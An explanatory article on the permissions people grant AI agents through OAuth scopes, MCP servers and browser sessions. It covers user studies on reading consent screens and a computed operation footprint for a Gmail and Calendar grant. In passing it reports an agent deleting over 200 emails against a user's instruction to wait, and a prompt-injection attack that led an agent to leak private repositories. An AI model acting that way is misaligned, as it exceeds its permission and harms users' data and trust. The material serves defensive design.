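# Unexpected permissions in access grants to AI agents, and how to show them before approval

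## What a person hands over when connecting an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools on someone's behalf. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini began as programs that answered questions, and they needed only the question from the user. To sort an inbox or repair a failing program, an assistant also needs access to the inbox or the code. A *grant* is the approval of that access by the user or an administrator at work. A grant often lets the agent do more than the user had in mind, and the page with the "Allow" button may do little to show this.

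Suppose Alice asks an agent to find the meeting requests in this week's mail and add them to her calendar. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) start from almost the same request in *MiniScope*, a design for confining agents. The agent needs access to both her email and calendar accounts, but if it held all her credentials, it might misread the instruction and delete mail. Ideally, they write, the agent could perform Alice's request "and nothing else".

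### One connection, step by step

The crudest way to give an agent access to an account is to give it the password, and applications once worked this way. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lists the problems with this. The application had to store the password, and it got far more access than it needed, with no time limit. The owner could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. OAuth, the standard by which one service lets another act on a user's account, replaces the password with a *token*, a credential that the service issues after approval and that grants a specific range of access for a specific period. Hardt's example is a printing service that fetches a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site without learning her username or password.

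Agent products package this exchange as a *connector*, a ready-made link to an outside service such as Gmail or Slack. When Alice presses "Connect" for her Google account, roughly the following happens.

1. The product sends her browser to a Google page. The request carries an identifier for the product, which its developer registered with Google beforehand, and a list of *scopes*. A scope is a named permission; in Google's developer guide it controls the "set of resources and operations" that a token permits. For Alice's job the product might ask for `gmail.readonly`, which Google describes as "View your email messages and settings", and `calendar.events`, which in Google's *Class CalendarService.ScopeConstants*, a reference page for programmers, reads "View and edit events on all your calendars".
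2. Google signs her in if necessary and shows the *consent screen*, the page that lists the requested permissions and asks her to approve them. According to Google's *How user authorization works*, the user approves each scope individually, so Alice could allow the mail and refuse the calendar.
3. If she approves, Google sends her browser back to the product with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends that it last ten minutes at most.
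4. The product presents the code to Google, proves its own identity and receives an access token. It may also receive a refresh token, which it can later exchange for new access tokens.
5. The agent starts work. Each time it wants an *operation*, meaning one action a service can perform on request, such as reading a message or deleting an event, it sends the token along. Google checks the token and performs the operation if the scopes cover it.

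None of these five steps specifies the job. The product sends Google a list of scopes, with no mention of meeting requests or this week. The token lets the agent open a message from 2019 as easily as one from this morning. Alice could not have asked Google for access much closer to her purpose, because the OAuth standard leaves each service to define its own scopes, and none of the Gmail scopes that Google lists limits access to a week's mail.

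The product can also keep its access after the meetings are in the calendar. Access tokens are short-lived (the sample in Hardt's text expires after 3,600 seconds), but a product with a refresh token can keep getting new ones.

*Grant time* is the moment before Alice clicks to approve, when she can still refuse or narrow the access. *Run time* is the period afterwards, when the agent is acting. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) criticises existing consent mechanisms for treating consent as a single event, when one request to an agent may set off a series of smaller actions across several services with nobody watching. Many products do ask again at run time before particular actions, but each of those questions covers only one step. If a question never appears, or Alice approves it without much thought, the agent can go as far as the original grant allows.

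### Grants without a consent screen

OAuth at least produces a list. Other common grants give the person less to read, or nothing.

An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for linking models to outside software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 such tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Connecting to a server elsewhere on the internet can look much like Alice's five steps, since the specification page Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends an OAuth-based flow for servers reached over the web, though it makes authorization optional. For a server on the person's own machine, the page advises against that flow and has the program take its credentials from the environment,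 meaning settings and keys already on the computer. A person who installs such a server may therefore never see a list of scopes, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers may have direct access to the user's system.

Giving a desktop agent a folder often works through a server of this kind. The Model Context Protocol project's beginner's guide has the reader type the chosen folders into a configuration file, after which the agent can read, create, move, rename and search for files there. The guide adds a caution: the server "runs with your user account permissions", so it can do whatever the person could do to those files by hand. Choosing a folder limits where the agent works and leaves open what it does there. Someone who wants one report summarised has also given the agent the means to move it. (In the guide's set-up the desktop program asks before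 each operation.)

Command-line access is much broader. Unless the product restricts it, an agent that can run commands can start any program the person's account can start, including programs that already hold passwords or tokens for other services.

An agent in a signed-in browser can do nearly everything the browser's owner can on each site, until the site requires a password again. A website identifies a signed-in visitor by a small file that the browser sends with every request, and it has no easy way to distinguish an agent's clicks from a person's. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found no way to set a permission policy for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

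At work, Alice may never be asked to approve the grant. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes an arrangement in which an administrator authorizes a connector once and employees inherit the access through their groups, so the connector is in place when they first log in.

### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for computer security. One of them, *least privilege*, holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", the same idea as the military's "need to know". Their main reason was to limit accidental damage, since a program cannot damage what it cannot access. They also pointed out that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check if few programs held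 it.

Organisations have seldom limited permissions to what each task requires. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), they settled for granting permissions by role because no one could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. Unused permissions then accumulate. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis in which the accounts of people and programs across several cloud services used only 1% of the permissions they held.

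Ordinary applications can come closer to the ideal because a developer has decided beforehand what the application does. Phone apps declare the permissions they want, and the user must grant them before the app can use the camera or contacts. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* requires developers to justify each scope by the feature that uses it. In its sample justification, an app needs the calendar scope to fill its scheduling screen. Google also advises developers to request access only when a feature needs it, so an app that can save an event should not request calendar access until the user presses "Add to Calendar".

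That advice assumes the person presses a button, but an agent typically has a text box, and the person may type anything into it. Surapani and colleagues describe how the model then turns the request into a plan, picks tools by reading their descriptions, and revises the plan after seeing the results. All of this happens after approval, so neither the developer nor the person knows at grant time which operations the agent will call. The product therefore requests enough permissions to cover whatever people may want from it. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that one fixed set of permissions that suffices for every task an agent supports will often exceed what any particular task requires.

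One example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in projects called repositories. If the user signs in with an older kind of access token that covers whole repositories, the agent gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would be enough for this task, but not for a later request to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

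The extra 38 tools matter even if the agent would never use them on its own, because an attacker can trick it into using them. A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, so an attacker can plant a command in something the agent will read. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Parkinson and colleagues point to a reported attack that the narrow token would have stopped, in which text in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

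The meaning of least privilege for agents is fairly settled on paper. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for permissions that fit the current task and change as the task does. There is more disagreement about whether anyone can work out those permissions in advance. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that software can compute them when it assigns the work, because a task reaches an agent as text. No company could do this for its staff. Parkinson and colleagues answer that such an estimate can be too narrow or too broad, and that an agent may discover new sub-tasks halfway through. Both are right about different requests, since someone could list the necessary operations beforehand for a job as specific as Alice's, but not for "Deal with my inbox."

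### Expected, needed, granted and actual access

"The agent has too much access" can mean two different things, and distinguishing them requires four sets. Each member of a set pairs an operation with the data it reaches, because the operation alone doesn't distinguish reading one message from reading ten years of messages.

- *Expected access* is what the person believes the agent will be able to do after approval.
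- *Needed access* is the least access with which the agent can do the task.
- *Granted access* is what the permissions listed in the grant allow under the service's own rules.
- *Actual access* is everything the agent will be able to do after approval, whether or not the consent screen names it.

Granted and actual access differ most clearly on a person's own computer, where someone may approve a short list of tools while the program that provides them runs with all the permissions of the account. Parkinson and colleagues use the term "effective authority" for something very close to actual access, and they include whatever the agent can bring about directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. "Agent" therefore has to include the software around the model. If that software holds a token that permits an operation, the operation is part of actual access even if the product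 does not yet have a tool for it.

The two complaints are then two subtractions:

unexpected access = actual access − expected access

excess access = actual access − needed access

A person who connects her mail to an agent with the read-only scope, thinking it covers only her messages, also gives the agent unexpected access to her mail settings. Another person gives an agent a folder of holiday photographs and asks how many show the dog, knowing that the agent could also rename or move them. The person knew about this access, so it is excess to the task but not unexpected.

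Much access is both at once, but the cases where the two differ call for different remedies. To find this week's meeting requests the agent may have to open a message from Alice's doctor, because it cannot know what the message contains until it has read it. She may not have thought of that. The access is unexpected and also needed, so taking it away would break the job, and the useful thing is to tell her before she approves. With the photographs there is nothing to tell, and the product could drop the extra permissions without the person missing them. (Expectations can also run the other way, when someone believes an agent can do a thing it cannot. That person ends up disappointed, which is a smaller problem.)

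Least privilege deals only with excess access. Saltzer and Schroeder's last principle, *psychological acceptability*, is more relevant to unexpected access. They argued that people make fewer mistakes when their mental picture of what they want to protect matches the mechanism they must use. Alice's picture is a sentence about meetings, while the mechanism is a pair of scopes. We can tell from her sentence that she expects the agent to read this week's mail and add calendar entries, but not whether she thinks it can also search her old mail or change existing appointments.

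## Why people expect less access than they grant

Alice asks for help with a few meetings, but the access she approves covers her whole mailbox and calendar. Research on phones, web accounts and agents suggests four reasons why someone like her may not notice the difference. She may approve the consent screen without reading it, or read it without foreseeing what it allows. She may think the task she typed, or a condition she attached to it, limits what the agent can do. Or she may judge the agent's access by the part of its work she can see. These reasons need different remedies, since a clearer screen, for example, does not help someone who approves it without reading.

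### Approving without reading

The classic measurements of whether people read permissions come from phones. In 2011 Android listed an app's permissions once, on the last page before installation, and the user could only accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online that autumn and interviewed 25 others, whom they watched installing apps on their own phones. They asked each interviewee to find a coupon app, without mentioning permissions. Of the 24 people whose attention they could score, four looked at the permissions, ten did not look but knew that the page listed them, and ten did not know the list existed. In the online survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. Among the respondents most concerned about privacy, 40.5% said they had.

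Three of the ten people who knew about the permission list said they used to read it but had stopped. Felt and colleagues suspected fatigue, because about 90% of apps showed such a list. One woman used to worry about apps that requested her location, but so many did that she stopped minding.

*Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in web accounts a decade later. The study surveyed 432 Google users, then had 214 of them install a browser extension that read the list of apps connected to their accounts, to compare their memory with the record. Of 95 people who had said they had not given an app access to their account, or were unsure, 52 had done so. Of the 143 people with at least one connected app, 49% had at least one that they hadn't known could access parts of their account. A few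 said they trusted any request that came through Google. About 80% rarely or never reviewed their connected apps afterwards.

Agents have added many more permission requests, because they often ask again while they run. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how software practitioners deal with these requests. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 people about agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which write code and run commands on the user's computer. They then based a survey on the recurring answers, and 115 practitioners completed it. The 107 who had noticed permission requests, or were unsure whether they had, answered the questions about them.

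| Answer | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| I am more likely to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| I am less likely to grant a request that does not fit the task | 67.3% |
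| I would never grant access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |

Fewer than half of these professionals say they read the requests carefully, and the true share is probably lower because they were describing their own conduct to researchers. The interviews suggest that one reason is habituation, in which a warning draws less response each time it reappears. One person had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Fatigue is slightly different because it comes from the number of decisions and can set in even when each one is new. Another interviewee said there was no point in having a fast assistant if they had to click something every ten seconds.

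Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure, and that a product should not treat a long run of "allow" clicks as a lasting preference. They cite a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove users are careless, since a careful reader would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. How people respond to harmful requests is a better test. In an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues also cite, a human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

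Some products have responded by asking for approval less often. According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in a mode where a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Users have fewer prompts to click through, but they also lose an occasional reminder of what the agent can do, so the original grant becomes their main chance to find out.

### Reading without foreseeing the consequences

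Felt and colleagues also tested whether people understand the permissions they look at. Each online respondent saw three permission labels and chose from a list what each one allowed an app to do. Only 8 of 302 people got all three right. Many of the mistakes were underestimates of what the app could do. The label "Modify/delete SD card contents" let an app change files that other apps had stored on the memory card, but only 42% of respondents realised this.

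Others overestimated what an app could do. Asked about permission to read text messages, 39% thought it also covered their e-mail. The permission to place calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make calls. The researchers wrote the camera question assuming that the permission did not cover the photo library, then discovered that any app could view and edit the library without permission.

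People also misjudge how long access lasts. Deleting an app from a phone does not end its access to a Google account, because Google stores the approval and the phone app is only one way of using it. Several users in the study by Balash and colleagues had deleted an app and assumed its access had ended. The connected apps in the study had held their access for 285 days on average.

When granting access to an agent, a person must also guess which steps it will choose. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates who had never used OpenClaw did five everyday tasks with it. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can run commands, change files and send messages. When the students asked for a two-day schedule, the agent wrote one and also saved it as a file in their folder, which surprised eight of the 20. They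 liked the schedule but had not expected a planning question to change anything on the disk. The researchers had set up the agent's access themselves, so the study shows what people expect from a task but little about how they read a consent screen.

Lay users can also overestimate what agents can access. In interviews for *PrivWeb* (2025), a privacy tool for agents that operate web pages, some participants wrongly believed that such an agent could collect company files stored on their laptops. An approval screen that lists only alarming possibilities could make this mistake more common.

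Some results suggest that people can understand permission screens. In tests of *OAuthHub* (2026), a design that narrows what apps receive through OAuth, between 87% and 97% of participants correctly identified what the narrowed requests granted. Strict marking also partly explains the low scores on Android. On one question about text messages, the correct answer had two parts. About half of the respondents ticked each part, but nobody ticked exactly those two, so every answer counted as wrong. Across the whole quiz, 21% of answers were entirely right and 53% contained at least one right choice.

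Most people can work out what a permission means if someone asks them and the wording is clear, so a better screen could help. But quiz results don't show what people do at home. In a quiz, people are made to look at the label, told that it matters and often given a list of possible answers. Some studies also put participants on their guard before the main questions. For example, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) opened with questions about privacy, which earlier research had found to make people more cautious. People approving access at home don't get these cues, and they are thinking about the task they want done.

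People can also agree to a screen they have not understood. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) describes an experiment in which 293 parents evaluated a learning app for children. Each parent saw one of six presentations of the app's privacy policy and took a quiz on it. In the versions that let parents continue whatever their score, 97.3% of those who scored below 80% still consented. A click on "Allow" is therefore poor evidence that someone has understood. The figure does not show whether these parents would have refused if they had understood, and some surely wanted the app regardless.

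### Taking an instruction for a limit

Unlike phone apps in 2011, an agent takes instructions in plain English, so a person can type a restriction to the program that holds the access, and the agent usually complies. People can naturally start to think of the typed words as a limit on the agent's access.

Even the task a person assigns can seem to limit an agent's access. An interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The agent had permission for everything it did. The request described what the person wanted, but no software enforced it as a limit on what the agent could change.

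Pochampally and colleagues found that people expected a safeguard that did not exist. In one task, students had the agent write and send an email to a professor. The agent sent it without showing them a draft, and all 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting at an average of 4.65 for this task and less than 3 for each of the others. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email, but still thought something should have stopped it until a person had reviewed the text.

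The best-known case happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety as director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She wanted OpenClaw to help with her mail and first tried it on a small "toy" inbox (Fortune, 2026), where it behaved well for weeks. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). On her real inbox, it deleted more than 200 messages. Yue, who called it a "rookie mistake", could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

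Her explanation involves a process called compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session fills the window, the agent's software compresses the earlier text to make room. The large inbox triggered compaction, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes how the agent lost Yue's instruction in the process.

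Compaction explains why the instruction failed that day, but it was able to fail because it was never part of the agent's permissions. A mail service checks only the agent's credential, so it could not enforce a sentence that Yue had typed to the agent. In the terms of the previous section, the agent's actual access included "delete any message" both before and after Yue wrote her instruction. The instruction made the agent less likely to delete messages, but only while it was in the model's context and the model followed it. It could also have failed if the model had misread it or followed a command that an attacker had planted in one of the messages.

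Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code distinguishes permission rules, which the program enforces, from the user's instructions, which influence what the model attempts but "don't change what Claude Code allows". OpenClaw's documentation also lists an enforced setting for whether it asks before running commands on the user's computer, ranging from never to always. In the standard set-up for a single trusted user, OpenClaw deliberately leaves these prompts off, and typing "confirm before acting" into the chat does not switch them on.

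The agent needed only read access for what Yue wanted at that stage. With a read-only credential, its attempts to delete would have failed no matter what information the model had lost, as long as it couldn't find a broader credential on her computer.

She told the agent to wait because she knew it could delete mail, so she may not have mistaken her instruction for a permission. The agent's power to delete was excess access, but it was hardly unexpected. She misjudged how reliably an instruction would restrain it. Other people may not distinguish between what an agent cannot do and what they have told it not to do. If someone asked Alice what her agent could do, for example, she might leave out anything she had forbidden.

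It is unclear how common this confusion is. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described their own use of OpenClaw. They conclude that users understood its permission model as a set of instructions, and cite a user who described the configuration as "a set of instructions your agent follows with full permissions". But that user may have understood the permissions and meant the description as a warning. Another user enforced a limit by putting the agent on a rented server, where it could not reach the files at home.

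### Judging the agent by its visible work

After weeks with the test inbox, Yue had good reason to think that the agent behaved well with a small amount of mail, but she could not tell from this how much it was able to do. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners also based their whole picture of an agent on what they saw of it, which was the changes it made, its logs and the reasoning it displayed. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood their agent's behaviour. But almost half of those interviewed, who had to explain themselves, described their understanding as partial or absent, and one said that it extended to "only observable things".

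An agent can seem to have less access than it does because some of its operations are hard to see and it may not use all its permissions. Of the survey respondents, 73.9% review the changes an agent makes, but only 26.2% watch which files it reads. Reading usually leaves no trace in the finished work. When Alice's agent is done, she sees three new events in her calendar, but not the forty messages it opened to find them. She also can't tell from the calendar that the agent could have deleted last year's appointments.

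In the same survey, 31.8% of respondents said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times, and 57.0% were more willing to grant access if they trusted the tool or its maker. Such trust is a reasonable basis for predicting how the agent will behave on similar work, but a poor guide to what could happen on a larger job or after an attack.

Novices may extend this trust even earlier. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports on 31 people who thought aloud while using two agent systems. One obstacle was that participants misunderstood how the agent worked, which the paper links to the agent's hidden plans and boundaries. Another was that they trusted it too soon, which the paper links to handing over credentials.

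In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of practitioners wanted lasting records of what an agent had done, and 45.8% wanted a clearer view of what it had accessed. A log would correct some false impressions, but only after the agent had acted, and it would list only the operations the agent had used, which may be a small share of those available to it. Not everyone would read the log, either, since 42.1% already skip some of the reasoning that agents display because they lack time or there is too much of it.

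### Developers and administrators who grant broadly

Some people knowingly grant too much access because granting too little causes more obvious problems. If a developer requests too few permissions, a feature breaks, users complain, and the developer has to send them all back to the consent screen. If the developer requests too many, everything works, and the extra permissions do no visible harm until an attacker exploits them or an agent uses them by mistake.

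Research on ordinary apps is consistent with this. Balash and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a third of the Android apps examined, and 90% of 150 Facebook apps, had more permissions than they needed. They also note that Google introduced permissions that users could approve individually in 2018, but in September 2021 services such as Dropbox and Zoom still made users accept all the requested permissions or none when connecting to a Google account. These figures don't explain why apps have excess permissions, and some developers may have copied a list of permissions from an example.

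Some practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues give agents blanket approval so that the agents can work without interruption, though several still keep certain commands, credentials or sensitive code out of reach. In a post collected by Ma and colleagues, one user complained that the agent kept asking for permission to do what it had been told to do, and added, "I feel like I haven't set things up correctly." The requests looked to this user like a configuration fault, and the obvious way to fix it is to grant more access.

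Administrators face the same choice on a larger scale, since one missing permission can hold up a whole department. Researchers have studied them much less than individual users, so we can only infer how often they grant broad access for this reason. Some may also overestimate a product's built-in protections. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that Claude Code has no file restrictions by default and can reach protected university data once the user approves a prompt. It says the most common mistake is believing that the built-in sandbox, which is meant to confine the agent, restricts everything.

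When an administrator sets up a connector, the employees who use it may be able to judge its access only by the tasks they give the agent and the results they get back.

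## Working out what the listed permissions allow

Google and Microsoft publish tables that list the operations each of their permissions allows. A product could use these tables to work out what a connector could do before anyone approves the grant or uses the connector, and the basic calculation is short.

### From scopes to operations

Let M(s) be the set of operations that a scope s authorises. A grant F is a set of scopes, and its *footprint* is the set of all operations that it lets its holder perform:

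A(F) = ⋃ M(s), taken over every scope s in F

The formula comes from *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026), a study of both companies' tables. An operation belongs to the footprint if at least one scope in the grant authorises it, and it counts once even if several do. Gmail's read-only scope, `gmail.readonly`, authorises 32 operations, and `gmail.compose`, which Google describes as "Manage drafts and send emails", authorises eight. Both let an app view the account's profile, list the drafts and open one. Those three operations count once, so a grant with both scopes covers 37 operations rather than 40.

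The tables don't give M(s) directly. Google's list the scopes that authorise each operation, so finding M(s) requires going through the whole table and collecting every operation whose list includes s. Any one scope on an operation's list is enough to authorise it. A developer who thought all of them were required would request far more scopes than necessary. In Xu's count, 46% of the operations in Google's tables have more than one authorising scope, and one operation has 73.

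The same sets can be used to compare scopes. Scope s is narrower than scope t if t allows everything s allows and something more, that is, if M(s) is a proper subset of M(t). If the sets are equal, the table gives no reason to prefer either scope. In Gmail, each of these scopes is narrower than the next: `gmail.send` (one operation), `gmail.compose` (eight), `gmail.modify` (50) and `mail.google.com` (53).

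Often neither of two scopes is narrower than the other. For example, `gmail.readonly` lets an agent open received mail but not send any, while `gmail.compose` lets it send mail but not open what arrives. Xu compared 8,952 pairs of scopes across the Google services that have at least two. The two scopes allowed exactly the same operations in 66% of the pairs, each allowed something the other did not in 23%, and one was strictly narrower in only about 11%. Requesting the narrower scope is good advice, but comparing the operations that two scopes allow often doesn't identify it, and some tasks have several smallest grants.

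### Google's and Microsoft's tables

Google publishes a *discovery document* for each of its APIs, the interfaces through which other programs use a service. This machine-readable file lists every operation, its options and the scopes that authorise it. Xu downloaded 517 of these documents, covering 23,852 operations. All but 249 of the operations had at least one scope. Microsoft has a single file for Graph, the interface to the mail, calendars, files and chats in Microsoft 365. Its 22,305 entries link 919 named permissions to the addresses at which a program can make requests.

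Other services take more work. Zhu and colleagues covered ten applications, including Slack, Notion and Zoom, by matching operations to scopes using each service's public documentation. Xu tried 1,263 API descriptions written in a standard format, taken from a public collection. Most recorded how a program proves its identity but included little about what it may do afterwards.

Even good tables omit many of the limits on an operation, which appear only in the accompanying text. In the Gmail document, `gmail.metadata` and `gmail.readonly` are both listed as authorising an app to open a message. An app with `gmail.metadata` gets the headers and labels without the body, and it cannot search, but these limits appear only in the text. A program that compared only the lists of scopes would treat both scopes as giving the same access to a message.

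Other omissions make a footprint look too large. For example, two Gmail operations show who else may manage a mailbox. Google allows them only to a service account (an identity that belongs to a program) with authority over a whole organisation. When that restriction is omitted, `gmail.readonly` appears to let any app use them.

A footprint can also understate what a scope allows. A Google support page, *The following scopes are categorised as "restricted"*, notes that `mail.google.com` includes any use of IMAP, SMTP and POP3. Ordinary mail programs use these older protocols to fetch and send messages, and Gmail's table of operations does not cover them. Options within an operation can also widen access. The Gmail operation that imports a message into the mailbox has a setting that adds any meeting invitations in the message to the user's calendar. The scope `gmail.insert`, "Add emails into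 your Gmail mailbox", authorises this operation, so an app with no Calendar scope could create appointments.

Microsoft's file does not record whether an operation requires two permissions together, so Xu treated every permission as sufficient by itself. The computed footprint is a good first estimate, but for all these reasons someone still has to check it against the documentation.

### Why names are a poor guide

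Comparing scopes by name is easier than using the tables. Going by the names, Google Calendar's `calendar.events.owned.readonly` looks like a restricted version of `calendar.events.readonly`. To test this impression when building MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues collected the operations behind each Calendar scope and placed one scope below another if its operations were a subset of the other's.

The order was the reverse of what the names suggest. `calendar.events.readonly` ranked below both `calendar.events.owned.readonly` and `calendar.events.public.readonly`, because each of those authorises more operations. Zhu and colleagues found a similar reversal between `calendar.events` and `calendar.events.owned`. Software designed to select the scope with fewer operations would choose wrongly if it inferred the hierarchy from the names.

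The names do contain some information that the method lists lack. The word "owned" means that the scope covers only calendars the person owns. In the method lists, `calendar.events.owned.readonly` and `calendar.events.public.readonly` look identical because they authorise exactly the same operations, and Zhu and colleagues merged them into one position in the hierarchy. But the first lets an agent read Alice's medical appointments, while the second lets it read a public calendar of football fixtures.

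If access consists of operations paired with data, then `calendar.events.owned.readonly` allows more operations on fewer calendars than `calendar.events.readonly`, so neither is narrower. Xu points out that adding such detail can only increase the number of scopes that cannot be ordered. The 23% above is therefore probably an underestimate.

The short scope descriptions also leave out permissions. The one for `gmail.modify` reads "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account", but the scope also lets an app trash or relabel any message and permanently delete drafts. According to Google's developer guide, the scope does not let an app permanently delete messages without going through the trash. This is true but easy to misread as a promise that mail is safe.

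Permissions labelled "read-only" also need checking. Google's cloud services have a scope called `cloud-platform.read-only`, which authorises 565 operations in 27 services. Xu counted 61 that change something. Xu inferred this mainly from the type of web request each operation uses, so some of the 61 may be harmless, but a product shouldn't tell people that a grant "can only read" based only on its name.

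Google's risk classes don't solve the problem either. Google labels each scope non-sensitive, sensitive or restricted, and the label determines how closely Google examines an app before the app can use that scope. The restricted class includes both `mail.google.com` and `gmail.metadata`, which allows ten operations and gives no access to the text of messages.

### The data behind the account

A footprint describes what an agent can do, but how much it can act on depends on the account. This is clearest in Microsoft's permissions. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026), a study of third-party apps for Microsoft 365, describes the main types of permission.

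A *delegated permission* lets an app act for a person who has signed in, and the app can access only what that person can. An *application permission* works without anyone signed in and gives the app access across the organisation, which may include every mailbox, file and chat. This kind of permission typically requires an administrator's consent. Microsoft also has permissions for a particular team or chat in Teams, so someone who owns two teams can give an app access to only one of them.

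A delegated permission and an application permission can have the same name. As a delegated permission, `Mail.Read` lets an agent read the mail of the person who approved it, but as an application permission it can let the agent read everybody's mail. Xu analysed the two types separately because having a permission in one form does not grant it in the other.

The names usually follow a pattern of resource, operation and constraint, and "All" is the constraint to watch for. `User.Read` allows an app to read the profile of the person who has signed in, while `User.Read.All` allows it to read the profiles of all users in the organisation. With a delegated permission, the app can't exceed the signed-in person's own rights, so "All" means everything of that kind that this person may see. A permission without "All" can still reach widely, as the application form of `Mail.Read` does.

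Google has a counterpart to application permissions. An administrator can give a service account authority over the organisation's whole domain, which lets the program using it act as any user there. The connector that Alice approves for herself uses delegated permissions, so its reach depends on what she can access. For example, the full Calendar scope covers what Google describes as "all the calendars you can access".

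If Alice has one calendar, that phrase covers her own appointments. Suppose her colleague Bob is an executive assistant who can edit the calendars of six directors. When Bob approves the same scope for the same agent, he also lets it rearrange the directors' meetings, even though none of them has approved this. The consent screen can show both Alice and Bob the same sentence, and the footprint is the same set of operations, but the agent could do much more damage with Bob's access.

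To work out the granted access from the footprint, one has to identify the data on which this particular person could perform each operation. Google could do that before Alice approves, because it knows which calendars she can edit. The company that makes the agent generally could not, because it has no access to her account yet. It could work out the operations from the public table, but would have to describe the data in general terms, such as "every calendar you can edit, including other people's".

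### The footprint of Alice's request

For Alice's task, one product might request the scopes from the first section, `gmail.readonly` and `calendar.events`. Another might request the widest scope for each service, `mail.google.com` and `calendar`.

The April 2026 version of Google's discovery document for Gmail lists 79 operations. Calendar has 37, according to Zhu and colleagues, and the scope `calendar` covers all of them, including 11 that act on events. The table sorts the operations by what they would let the agent do.

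| What the agent could do | Narrow request | Broad request |
|---|---|---|
| List and open messages, conversations, drafts, labels and attachments; see the account profile and the history of changes | 11 | 11 |
| Start or stop notifications about changes in the mailbox | 2 | 2 |
| Read mail settings, such as filters, forwarding addresses and the holiday reply | 19 | 19 |
| Write, change, delete and send drafts; send messages | 0 | 5 |
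| Create, change and delete labels; relabel messages | 0 | 7 |
| Move messages and conversations to the trash or back | 0 | 4 |
| Place messages directly in the mailbox | 0 | 2 |
| Permanently delete messages and conversations | 0 | 3 |
| See, add, import, change, move and delete events; watch for changes to them | 11 | 11 |
| View, create, change, empty and delete whole calendars | 0 | 6 |
| See and change who has access to a calendar | 0 | 7 |
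| See and change the list of calendars Alice follows | 0 | 7 |
| Check when people are free, read calendar settings and colours, stop notifications | not counted | 6 |
| **Footprint** | **43** | **90** |

No operation belongs to both services, so the Gmail and Calendar figures can be added. The narrow total may be slightly low, because `calendar.events` can also authorise housekeeping operations such as stopping notifications.

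The broad request allows more than twice as many operations, and the additions include most of what Alice would worry about. An agent with it could write to her contacts in her name, permanently delete her mail, or share her calendar with a stranger. The Gmail part is also hard to justify, because Google tells developers in its guide to request `mail.google.com` only if their app has to delete mail permanently without using the trash, and nothing in Alice's job requires that.

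The broad `mail.google.com` scope, which Google describes as permission to "read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email", doesn't cover the remaining 26 Gmail API operations. These change settings, for instance by creating a filter or adding a forwarding address, and they require separate scopes.

The narrow request allows more than it appears to. Nineteen of its Gmail operations, more than half, read settings, which have nothing to do with meeting requests. Six of these would not work on an ordinary account, because two need the organisation-wide authority described earlier and four concern a form of encryption that requires special hardware keys. The other 13 would still let the agent see, among other things, where Alice's mail is forwarded.

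Besides adding events, the Calendar permission lets the agent change or delete any event on any calendar Alice can edit. A product could ask for `calendar.events.owned` instead, which would exclude calendars that other people share with her. But Google's description of that scope also includes changing and deleting events, so the agent could still change or delete her own appointments.

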